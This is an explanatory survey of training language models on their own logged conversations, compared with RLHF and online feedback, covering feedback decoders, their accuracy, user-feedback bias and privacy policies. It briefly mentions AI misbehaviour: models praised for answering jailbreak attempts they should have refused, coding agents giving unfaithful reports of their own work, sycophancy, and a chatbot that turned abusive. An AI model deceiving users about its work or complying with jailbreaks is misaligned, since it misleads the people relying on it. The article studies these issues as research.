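# Training language models on their own past conversations, compared with online feedback methods

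## What retrospective and online training are

Retrospective training improves a language model using its past conversations. The logs of a deployed model include users correcting it, rephrasing their requests, thanking it or giving up. Software infers from these logs how the user received each reply, and the developer uses the results to train the model without needing new human labels. Online feedback methods instead repeatedly collect feedback on the current model's replies and use it to update the model. That feedback may come from annotators, a second model that scores replies, or people using the live product. Both approaches are part of post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers after it has learned to predict text.

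*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of conversation a model can be trained on. A user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

A paid annotator would usually see this request without what came next, and would pick the best of two or more candidate replies, such as the one above and a bare "YES". This tells the developer how the replies compare, which is useful, but the judgment comes from someone who never needed the answer and who follows guidelines. If the guidelines favour informative replies, the annotator may well pick the longer one.

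If the user had pressed a thumbs-down button, the developer would know that this user disliked this reply, but not whether the problem was a factual error, the tone or the format. The developer would also have no better reply to compare it with.

Someone who reads the log later can see from the complaint that "YES" was acceptable, that the words after it were the problem, and roughly what a good reply would have been. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information by having the model rewrite its earlier reply when a user's follow-up asks for a change, then training it to prefer the rewrite. But the reader has to infer a judgment nobody gave. If the user had closed the window instead of complaining, the log would look the same whether they were satisfied or annoyed.

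A complaint is implicit feedback, meaning something people say or do in ordinary use that suggests whether they are satisfied. A thumbs-down is solicited feedback, a judgment people give through a feature built to collect it.

### The policy and the logged record

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions more than others. The rule that chooses the actions is called the policy. For a language model, an action is a reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the policy as π(y | x), the probability of reply y in context x. Models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that in the water example the policy gives the long reply a probability of 0.6 and the bare "YES" 0.2. Training on the user's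 complaint should shift probability from the long reply to "YES".

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, spell out what a log should hold for this purpose. Their method, ReSpect, stores four things for every reply:

- the context: everything the model had to go on, here the question and the instruction about format;
- the reply itself;
- the propensity: the probability the deployed model gave that reply when it produced it, here 0.6;
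- what followed: the rest of the conversation, here the complaint.

A feedback decoder is a model that reads a reply and what follows it, then labels what follows as positive, neutral or negative feedback. One conversation yields several records, which overlap because the context of a later reply contains all the earlier turns. ReSpect drops the final reply of each conversation because nothing follows it.

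Propensity is the item most likely to be missing. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had no access to the probabilities that OpenAI's models gave to their own words. Comparing a reply's original probability with its current one shows how far the policy has moved since the conversation. If the current policy gives the long reply a probability of 0.06, down from 0.6 at the time, the fault is already mostly gone, and a method that uses both figures can penalize that reply a tenth as much.

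Replies used as training data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if an older version or a different model did. Lambert points out that "on-policy" has a strict and a loose use. In the reinforcement learning literature, on-policy data must come from the exact current state of the model. People who tune models on preferences often also apply the term to replies from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint (saved version) from which tuning began. In the strict sense, a model's logged conversations become off-policy the first time the model is updated. The WildChat replies were off-policy from the start because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues were training smaller open models, Qwen3 and Olmo3.

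### RLHF in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard of comparison for most of this work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers with supervised learning. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts a numerical score for any reply. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated new replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of those that scored well.

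Most of the prompts came from customers who tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website and were notified that their data could be used to train later models. Contractors, rather than these customers, judged the responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure therefore fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

### Where the signal comes from, and when the model changes

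Chen and colleagues distinguish ReSpect from RLHF because it needs no external annotation. This distinction concerns the source of the training signal, which can be annotators, solicited reactions or implicit feedback. Developers also choose separately when to update the model. They can do it once from a fixed log, in rounds of deployment and retraining, or more or less continuously. Any of these schedules can be combined with any of the signals, and five systems illustrate the variety.

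RLHF gets its training signal from annotators. Ouyang and colleagues note that the ranking and training steps can be repeated, with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, so RLHF counts as training in rounds. In their own project, though, most comparisons involved outputs of the earlier supervised models, so the process was close to a single pass.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on a fixed set of one million logged examples. The model predicts whether a reply will earn a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. These reactions are solicited feedback as defined above, because the product offers the heart as a button for judging replies, though the researchers call them implicit.

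ReSpect uses implicit feedback in rounds. Hindsight self-distillation, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, also uses implicit feedback. It trains the model toward the response the same model would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. The offline version trains on a log, while the online version updates the model after each user message. The fifth system comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

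| Source of the signal | Once, from a log | In rounds | Continuously, or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | – | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | – |
| Solicited reactions | Meta's reward model for Love reactions | – | – |
| Implicit feedback | Hindsight self-distillation, offline version | ReSpect | Hindsight self-distillation, online version; Cursor's Composer |

The bottom row of the table has entries in every column, so a developer who does without annotators doesn't have to train on old logs. Cursor describes no annotators in the loop that rewards Composer, and that loop is about as close to live as any in the literature. A signal from users doesn't always replace annotators, though. Han and colleagues trained the policy against the Love score together with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, both built on expert annotators' judgments.

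The columns are less distinct than the rows. Strictly speaking, Cursor's five-hour cycle is a very short round. ReSpect is a hybrid in a different way. Within each round, it trains entirely offline on a fixed log, and the model generates no new replies during training. Between rounds, the retrained model goes back to users, and their reactions to its new behaviour enter the next log. Chen and colleagues call this a "hybrid offline-online process". They also keep all the earlier data, so by the third round the training set mixes replies from three versions of the model, and only the newest replies are close to on-policy.

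When comparing results, it helps to separate the source of the signal from the timing. The source mainly determines how many errors the labels contain and how many replies get a label, while the timing determines how stale the data are. If a retrospective method does worse than an annotator-based online method in a test, either factor could be the cause, and that test alone is not enough to tell which.

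### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" is also confusing, because in much of the technical literature it doesn't refer to users. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how often the copy of the model that writes replies receives the latest weights from the copy in training. A method is online if this happens after every update, semi-online if it happens every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and offline if it happens only once, before training starts. No users saw the model's replies in this study. A reward model scored its replies to general requests from the WildChat log, and a program checked its answers to mathematics problems from NuminaMath, a separate collection.

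Jin and colleagues use "online" in the same way. One of their methods samples new replies to logged requests during training, uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of each batch, and trains on that pair with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a preferred and a rejected reply. They call this "online DPO", although the logged conversations ended long before training.

In the other sense, online means that feedback comes from people who are using the model now. Cursor also has an older model, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes training Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject. The online version of hindsight self-distillation is meant to be online in this sense too, but so far Kleine Buening and colleagues have tried it only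 with language models playing the users.

A system can be online in one sense and not in the other. RLHF is online in the first sense during its last step, when the policy writes fresh replies for the reward model to score, even if the contractors finished their work months earlier. Meta's reaction-based training is also online in this sense, because the reward model scored new replies, although the hearts came from a stored log. In practice, using a reward model lets developers test an update and catch a bad one before users see it, whereas learning from live users requires putting each new version in front of them.

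### Early systems

Research on learning from deployed conversations predates ChatGPT, and the early projects differed in whether they asked users for feedback. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated how satisfied the user was after each message. If the estimate was high, the user's message became a new example for the bot to imitate. If it was low, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became training data for a second task, predicting such feedback. The team periodically retrained the bot on all the collected data. The method still needed annotators, because the satisfaction estimate relied on ratings that crowdworkers had given beforehand.

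Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and gathered about 45,000 exchanges. The page had buttons for liking and disliking a reply, and a questionnaire followed the chat. People pressed the buttons too seldom to provide a good training signal, so the team used cues in the text, such as positive sentiment and laughter. The team trained offline so that they could test each policy before release, and cited the chatbot that Microsoft had to delete in 2016 after it became abusive within a day. Their method beat other offline techniques, but human raters scored its bots below the language model with no reinforcement learning (about 12 against 16 on the summed ratings), probably in part because the trained bots repeated themselves.

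*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) used solicited feedback throughout. Players of a cooperative card-collecting game typed instructions to a software partner and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched it move, knowing that their feedback would be used to train it. Over repeated rounds of deployment and retraining, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points.

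At the other extreme, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used no explicit feedback, such as ratings. They took 3.1 million replies from the public deployment of Meta's BlenderBot and labelled each one by whether the user wrote back and by the length and mood of the response. They used these labels to train a classifier that chose among 20 candidate replies, but did not retrain the language model itself or redeploy the resulting system. Selecting replies likely to keep users writing raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, while selecting for joyful user responses of at least five words halved it.

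ReSpect, which Artzi co-wrote, combines these two lines of work. It keeps the card game's rounds of deployment and retraining but removes the buttons, so the only evidence left is what users say afterwards.

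## Which conversations to use and how much feedback they contain

Without rating buttons or annotators, a developer has to learn what users thought of a reply from the log alone. Some of the data needed for training is easy to save when the model writes the reply but hard to reconstruct later. Even a complete log can give a misleading picture of what users thought, because they don't comment on many replies and comment on some kinds far more than others.

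### What to store

The stored context has to include everything that went into the model, which is often more than the visible chat. It can include the operator's instructions, saved facts about the user, uploaded files and the output of any tools. *CARE* (2026) describes training a customer-service agent on the production logs of an existing system, using records that contain the tool definitions and every tool call and result. A reply can read well and still conflict with the facts of the business. For example, it might promise a refund that the payment system has just rejected, and only the tool result would show the mistake.

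Cutting the context short can also make feedback misleading. In Meta's heart-reaction data, Han and colleagues kept up to ten turns of history for each reply. With a limit like that, the record of a long conversation loses any instruction given at the start, so a later complaint that the model ignored it looks unfounded.

Without a record of the model version, a developer can't separate complaints about the current model from complaints about a fault that an update has since fixed, or tell on-policy data from off-policy data. The version also helps if the log lacks the propensity, which is the probability the model gave its reply. A developer that still has the old weights, the full context and the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is) can recompute this probability by running the old model over the stored reply. Researchers using a public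 log of another company's model can't do this.

Sometimes even the original reply is unusable. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training a Llama model on ChatGPT's output, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies from the surrounding context. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's reply therefore follows a Llama reply that the user never saw, and the complaint may not fit the new reply.

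A reply's implicit label comes from the turns that follow it, so the last reply in a conversation gets none. A conversation with only one question and one answer therefore yields no labels. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, so about 39% of the replies (1 ÷ 2.54) are last replies.

*Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026), an audit of a corpus of chats, recommends storing each record with its source, collection date, permitted uses and retention conditions. It also recommends counting separately the records that a pipeline took in, those left after removing duplicates, those that passed legal and quality checks, and those that a training job used. A pipeline can take in a very large number of records and use only a small number of them for training.

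### How often users react

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat by type. It classed 27.07% as initial requests and 40.40% as new requests. Another 26.51% were "re-attempts with feedback", in which the user refines the request, adds a clarification or indicates what was wrong with the reply. Users repeated themselves without adding anything in 4.77% of messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%. Re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn, probably because people who are still writing by then often haven't got what they want.

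At these rates, a million user messages would contain about 265,000 re-attempts with feedback and 12,500 messages of praise. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, or 1,000 in a million. They raised that share to 10% in their million training examples, or 100,000 hearts. Collecting that many would take about 100 million replies, unless they used some hearts more than once.

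The comparison is rough. The WildChat figures count users' messages, while Meta's figure, from 2025, counts the chatbot's. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for sharing their logs, while Meta AI's users had an ordinary consumer product and had to press and hold a message to leave a heart. A heart can express only approval, so it is fairer to compare hearts with praise, which is about 12 times as common as hearts, than with corrections. Jin and colleagues expect their percentages to change considerably as models improve and users adapt.

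The WildChat percentages also seem to leave out conversations with only one user message. If 27.07% of messages are initial requests, the counted conversations average 3.7 user messages, compared with 2.54 turns for the whole collection. Including the single-message conversations would lower the estimate from 265,000 re-attempts per million to about 220,000.

The definition of feedback makes a bigger difference than any of this. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found a critique of the model in only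 15% of WildChat conversations (20,148 of the 135,901 unique conversations left after removing recurring prompt templates). The first study is small and the second counts conversations instead of messages, but a developer who used them to budget for labelled data could get very different totals.

Users of newer products still complain often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found dissatisfaction in 17.9% of a comparison sample of 849 messages to coding agents. The share was 40.3% in another 849 messages, from cases where users had challenged an agent's account of its own work. Some of those users had rerun the build and could name the version that was still broken, while most people can't check a chatbot's answer that specifically.

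### Why silence is hard to read

A user who stops writing may be satisfied or annoyed, or may have believed a wrong answer. Search engines can use a click on a result as a sign of interest even when the user says nothing, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) points out that many chat products have almost no such clicks.

*Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to feedback: the difficulty of checking an answer, and problems with common ground between user and model, with communication, and with how informative the feedback is. Users of a chatbot built for the study to help them past these barriers gave significantly more feedback, and more specific feedback, than users of ordinary ChatGPT. The lack of feedback in a log is therefore partly due to the product's design. Because answers can be hard to check, users may also complain several times about a clumsy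 true answer but not at all about a confident false one.

People who do reply often don't express their dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had users report when they were dissatisfied, and the rate in English conversations was 17.8%. They then tested whether models could detect these cases from the users' messages. The models scored at most 15 percentage points above guessing, on a scale where guessing would score about 17.8% and perfect detection 100%.

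Approval is also often implicit. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals that the assistant made in WildChat conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them, went along with another 41.3% without saying so, and neither acknowledged nor built on 24.3%. A feedback decoder that counted only explicit acceptance would therefore miss most acceptances. One that treated every follow-up as a correction would misread some new requests as complaints about the previous response. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up may advance the task instead of revising it. For example, "Now add a chart" could mean that the chart was missing or that the user is ready for the next step.

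Training methods differ in how they treat replies that got no reaction. ReSpect drops such a reply if it ends the conversation, whereas Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0, the negative class. One message in a thousand had a heart, so nearly all of those negatives were replies the user had not judged.

### Who gives feedback, and about what

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. Perhaps half the replies are good, and users rate 10% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. But the totals would be the same if two thirds of the replies were bad and users rated 15% of each kind. The paper's shortcut for this case is to assume that about half the replies are good, and its statistical model then allows a wide margin around the resulting rates. To tell which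 explanation is true, a developer needs other evidence, such as judgments on a random sample of replies.

How users give feedback also affects how positive it is. In WildChat, re-attempts with feedback outnumber praise by 21 to 1. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of Claude users' thumbs ratings in October 2024 were positive, but warns that the users who give these ratings are self-selected. The products and models differ, but a gap this wide suggests that people type feedback when they want something changed and press a button more often when they are pleased.

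The amount of feedback also varies by topic. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding", and that users often leave a heart to end a chat warmly. Users seldom react positively to a refusal, even a justified one, so a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

To study which requests draw feedback, Liu and colleagues sampled user messages from WildChat and LMSYS, a log from the website Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models. From each log they took 1,000 messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. In both logs, an automatic toxicity score was slightly higher for the messages that had led to praise. The researchers read some of these exchanges and found users praising the model for answering requests it should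 have refused. In LMSYS, many were attempts at jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to go further.

The team scored the quality of the requests with an existing rubric. Requests that led to praise had the highest average quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS. In WildChat, this was perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions. Praise is therefore a safer guide in a log of people doing everyday tasks than in a log of people testing what a model will do. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback. They made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among the rest.

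Sincere feedback may still apply only to the person who gave it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would serve most people worse. The study used a language model to decide which negative feedback from public logs should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model passed only 47.9% of it, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the verdicts. If the same share held for the 265,000 re-attempts in the example above, about 127,000 would suit a general-purpose model, and the rest might help to personalise it.

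Users disagree about basic matters of style. Among 5,000 WildChat users whose preferences Jin and colleagues summarised, 49.9% favoured expansive replies and 36.0% concise ones. A few heavy users could therefore skew a model towards their own preferences. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on equal amounts of data from 1,268 users and from only 10, and the larger group's data produced the better model.

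*CARE* makes three separate decisions: which conversations are good enough to train on, how to divide a fixed training budget among them, since some situations dominate the log, and whether their wording can be improved without changing what the agent does. It admits only complete conversations in which its checks find no problem, and it never fills gaps with rejected ones. This strict filter suits a model that will imitate the examples, but a method that learns from complaints needs some of the conversations the filter removes.

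### Permission and privacy

Developers may not be free to use every conversation they hold. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing for training is on by default and users can turn it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Anthropic now requires people on Claude's personal plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats, a change it announced in 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, although The Decoder described the change as requiring users to actively opt out. In Google's Gemini, use for training depends on a setting called Keep Activity. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the companies' related help pages.

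| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | Trains on chats while Keep Activity is on |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts |
| Retention | Deletes chats within 30 days after the user clears them, with exceptions for de-identified data, security and law | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days; longer for chats flagged as violations | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
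| Effect of a rating | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | With Keep Activity off, still collects the feedback and up to 24 hours of chats |

The bottom row of the table matters for the makeup of the data as well as for privacy. When people who have opted out of training rate a conversation, it can enter the training log, but their unrated conversations stay out. Rated and unrated conversations therefore come from different groups of people. The default settings for business users also keep much professional work out of the logs.

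Opt-outs differ in whether they cover past conversations, which matters for a method that trains on them. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations. Anthropic's also excludes a Claude user's earlier chats from future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

A finished model might also repeat private details from the conversations it was trained on. Language models can reproduce rare passages from their training data word for word, and chats contain names, addresses and medical details. The risk depends partly on which words the developer trains the model to produce. Fine-tuning on a reply that quotes a user's address makes the model more likely to write that address. If the method trains only on replies, the model is less likely to repeat an address that appears only in the user's message. Repetition increases the risk, and the conversations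 most useful for retrospective training are repetitive. A user who asks for five revisions of a personal letter may get five replies containing the same names.

Both companies say they filter personal information before training. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its Privacy Filter model can overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

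Constantin was following up a 404 Media investigation, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. They don't see usernames, but Constantin adds that they can see a summary of the user's saved memories, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have switched the setting on. A year earlier, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported similar accounts from people reviewing Meta's chatbots.

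OpenAI now tells users in its help pages that staff and service providers may read their chats to improve its models unless they have opted out. Cox's reporting suggests that few users know this. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Court of Justice that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't identify them.

In Project Lily, external contractors annotate conversations from a deployment log. Retrospective training can instead use software to label the same conversations, so fewer strangers need to read them. But contractors can judge a conversation's last reply, or one that the user didn't comment on, and a developer can give them a random sample, which corrects for how unevenly users volunteer feedback. People also still have to read some conversations to check the software's labels. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations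 themselves to measure how well their automatic labeller worked, and a company that wants the same check on private chats has to let someone read some of them.

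## Detecting feedback in users' replies, and how often detection is wrong

A feedback decoder has to work even on tasks the model is bad at, because feedback is most useful there. Chen and colleagues think this is possible because people express approval and annoyance in a fairly small range of ways, whatever the topic. Someone who overhears "no, not that one" knows that something went wrong without knowing which one the speaker wanted. Similarly, a language model might recognise the complaint even if it couldn't have chosen correctly itself.

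They tested this hypothesis with the game that ReSpect learns from. A person and a model both see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes, in different orders. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in writing, and the model selects and deselects shapes until it has exactly the targets or runs out of turns. The shapes are ambiguous, so one player may see a bat where another sees a lowercase w. The model, IDEFICS2-8B, handles both images and text. It completed only 31% of games at the start, so players had many mistakes to point out.

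Three crowdworkers later annotated the same 5% sample of games, and their answers support the hypothesis. They agreed on exactly what the model should have selected in 65% of turns, on whether its selection was right in 85%, and on whether the player was satisfied in 93%.

### How ReSpect's decoder works

ReSpect's feedback decoder reads only the model's last two selections and the player's message after each, as text without the images. Chen and colleagues found that more history seemed to distract it. The prompt asks whether the player's latest message is positive or negative feedback, and the decoder answers in one word. The prompt also gives hints, none of them specific to tangrams. Corrections and words such as "no" and "undo" often indicate negative feedback, while "good", "yes" or moving on often indicates positive feedback.

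In one game, the model selected a shape and the player wrote "no that is a bird, try again", which should get a negative label. A reply of "correct" followed by a description of the next target should get a positive label.

The decoder has two versions. The binary version must label every message positive or negative, and is told to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral. The three-way version can also answer "neutral", which in effect removes the reply from training. It is more cautious and labels more of the approving messages as neutral. The team also tried asking the model for a numerical score, but the scores didn't match how often the feedback was really positive.

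The decoder is the original IDEFICS2-8B, while a separate copy learns to play the game. Chen and colleagues kept the two separate because they expected training on so little data to damage the model's general knowledge of language. The decoder therefore didn't improve along with the player, but its accuracy stayed stable from round to round.

A decoder's precision is the share of the messages it labels positive that really are positive, and its recall is the share of the really positive messages that it finds. Chen and colleagues report precision consistently above 90%, based on about 1,000 annotated turns per round. They grouped turns that were actually neutral with those that were actually positive, so a "positive" label from the decoder counts as correct unless the player was dissatisfied.

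The figure shows that the decoder rarely labels a complaint as approval, which would be the most damaging error for a method that imitates approved replies. It doesn't show how many of the "positives" were real approval rather than messages that expressed no opinion, or how much approval the decoder missed. About 15% of the decoder's outputs were false negatives. In one example, the player showed approval by moving on to the next target, and the decoder labeled the reply negative even though its prompt lists moving on as a positive sign. Annotators judged 33% of turns positive in the first round and 50% in the last. If the decoder wrongly marked 15% of all turns as negative, it missed between 30% and 45% of the approval.

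### Types of feedback

Players of the tangram game have little to say except whether a selection was right. For open-ended chat, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) distinguishes five types of feedback. One of the researchers found 101 cases in 223 conversations from the LMSYS log, which remained from an initial 300 after offensive and non-English ones were removed. The examples in the table are invented, and in all of them the user has asked for a packing list for a trip to Oslo.

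| Type | Invented example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I'm looking for a list of things to pack for Oslo in winter." | 37 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | "No, I'm going in January, so replace the shorts with thermals." | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "How many jumpers is 'some jumpers'?" | 24 |
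| Positive feedback | "Perfect, thanks!" | 9 |

The first four types count as negative. A request for clarification is the mildest, since it suggests that the reply was broadly right but left something out. The categories don't include users who see an error and continue without mentioning it, because their messages contain no feedback.

Other projects classify feedback differently. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats relevant follow-up questions as positive because they suggest that the user is engaged. The prompt in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) counts a request for clarification as negative if it suggests that the previous answer failed, and counts thanks as positive only if the user is clearly thanking the assistant for a useful answer. ReSpect treats moving on to the next step as approval, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues look only for explicit cues. A question like "How many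 jumpers?" could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in another, even if both decoders apply their own definitions correctly. This makes accuracy figures from different projects hard to compare.

### Accuracy in open conversation

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the open model Mixtral to find passages of feedback and classify them by type. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the researcher had found, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. When a match also required the right type, these fell to 28% and 38%. Mixtral never confused positive feedback with negative. The team considers many of the false alarms debatable. In one, a user asked how the model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the researcher labeled it a new question.

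The team then ran Mixtral on the full LMSYS log and extracted 173,859 examples of feedback. If Mixtral's precision was the same on the full log, only about 75,000 of these examples would match a human annotator's judgment.

Liu and colleagues used the same five types to test a decoder based on GPT-4o-mini in two ways. In the easier test, each excerpt had two user messages with a reply between them, and the second user message always contained feedback. In the harder test, the decoder had to label every follow-up message in their 109 fully annotated conversations.

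| GPT-4o-mini, feedback or no feedback | Selected excerpts | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 61.1% |
| Recall | 69.2% | 35.9% |

The perfect precision in the first column is partly due to the choice of excerpts, which gave the decoder few chances to raise a false alarm. In whole conversations, the decoder missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. About 67% of the messages scored in this test contained feedback, so a program that always answered "feedback" would have been more accurate than the decoder, which was right 41.6% of the time.

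Liu and colleagues also tested a three-way version, which labelled each message as positive, negative or no feedback. In whole conversations, only 26% of its positive labels and 30% of its negative labels matched the human labels. Its overall accuracy was 55.4%, higher than in the binary test. That can't happen if both tests scored the same messages in the same way, because a correct three-way label always implies a correct binary one. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general finding that accuracy falls sharply when nobody has selected the messages in advance.

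### Why the game is easier than open chat

In the tangram game, the player knows the right answer, sees each selection immediately and needs the model to fix any mistake. The players were workers who earned a bonus for a successful game, so they had a reason to point out errors. Chatbot users may not know whether an answer is right, may have several goals at once, and can change the subject at any time.

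Approval is also much rarer in open chat, and this alone lowers a decoder's precision. Suppose 5% of messages express approval, and a decoder detects 60% of these while wrongly labelling 2% of the other messages as positive. Out of 1,000 messages, it detects 30 of the 50 that express approval and mislabels 19 of the other 950. Its precision is 30 out of 49, or about 61%.

If 40% of 1,000 messages from a game expressed approval, the same decoder would find 240 of those 400 and mislabel 12 of the other 600, for a precision of 95%. If only 1% did, its precision would fall to about 23%. The 1% case is realistic, because Peng and colleagues classed 1% of a sample of 10,000 WildChat follow-ups as positive, 17% as negative and 82% as neutral. A precision of 90% in the game is therefore a poor guide to the same decoder's precision on a chatbot's log.

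### Results from 2026

The decoder in *WildReward* uses a newer and larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Peng and colleagues read 200 of its labels and judged most of the positive and negative ones correct. For the final dataset, the model sorted messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level unless there was strong evidence for another. The team later discarded most of the neutral messages.

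This cautious rule reduces false labels but also discards some real approval. To recover it, Peng and colleagues relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had praised a reply to a similar message within two turns, which added about 12,310 positive examples. The idea held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked, but with a sample this small the true error rate could easily be 5% or 25%.

Saito and colleagues used labels from the users themselves and measured average precision, which summarises a decoder's precision as it goes from finding only the clearest cases to finding all of them. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, but about 20% when also given the reply that the user was responding to. Guessing would score 17.8%. Saito and colleagues suggest that the extra context led GPT-5.1 to misclassify ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction. A much smaller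 model that they had trained for the task scored highest, at about 33%.

Some complaints only make sense alongside the user's previous message. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got one, and wrote "SHORTER". Saito and colleagues tried methods for finding unusual messages, and adding the user's previous message raised one method's score from 20% to 33%. The right amount of context seems to depend on the method.

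These results don't necessarily conflict with Peng and colleagues' good impression of their decoder. They checked whether the labels fitted what users wrote. Users in the other study could be dissatisfied without showing it in their replies, and even a better decoder couldn't detect that dissatisfaction from the text.

### What random errors cost

If a decoder's mistakes are random, more data can make up for them. Let a satisfied user's true label be +1 and a dissatisfied user's be −1. Suppose the decoder flips each label with probability e, whatever the conversation is about. The average label is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, for satisfied users and −(1 − 2e) for dissatisfied users. Every real difference between two kinds of reply therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e.

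For example, suppose one style of reply satisfies 60% of users and another satisfies 50%. If the decoder flips 30% of labels, the first style appears to satisfy 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and the second still 50%. The better style still scores higher, but by 4 points instead of 10.

The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a difference 1 − 2e times as large.

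| Share of labels flipped | Remaining signal (1 − 2e) | Data needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.56 times |
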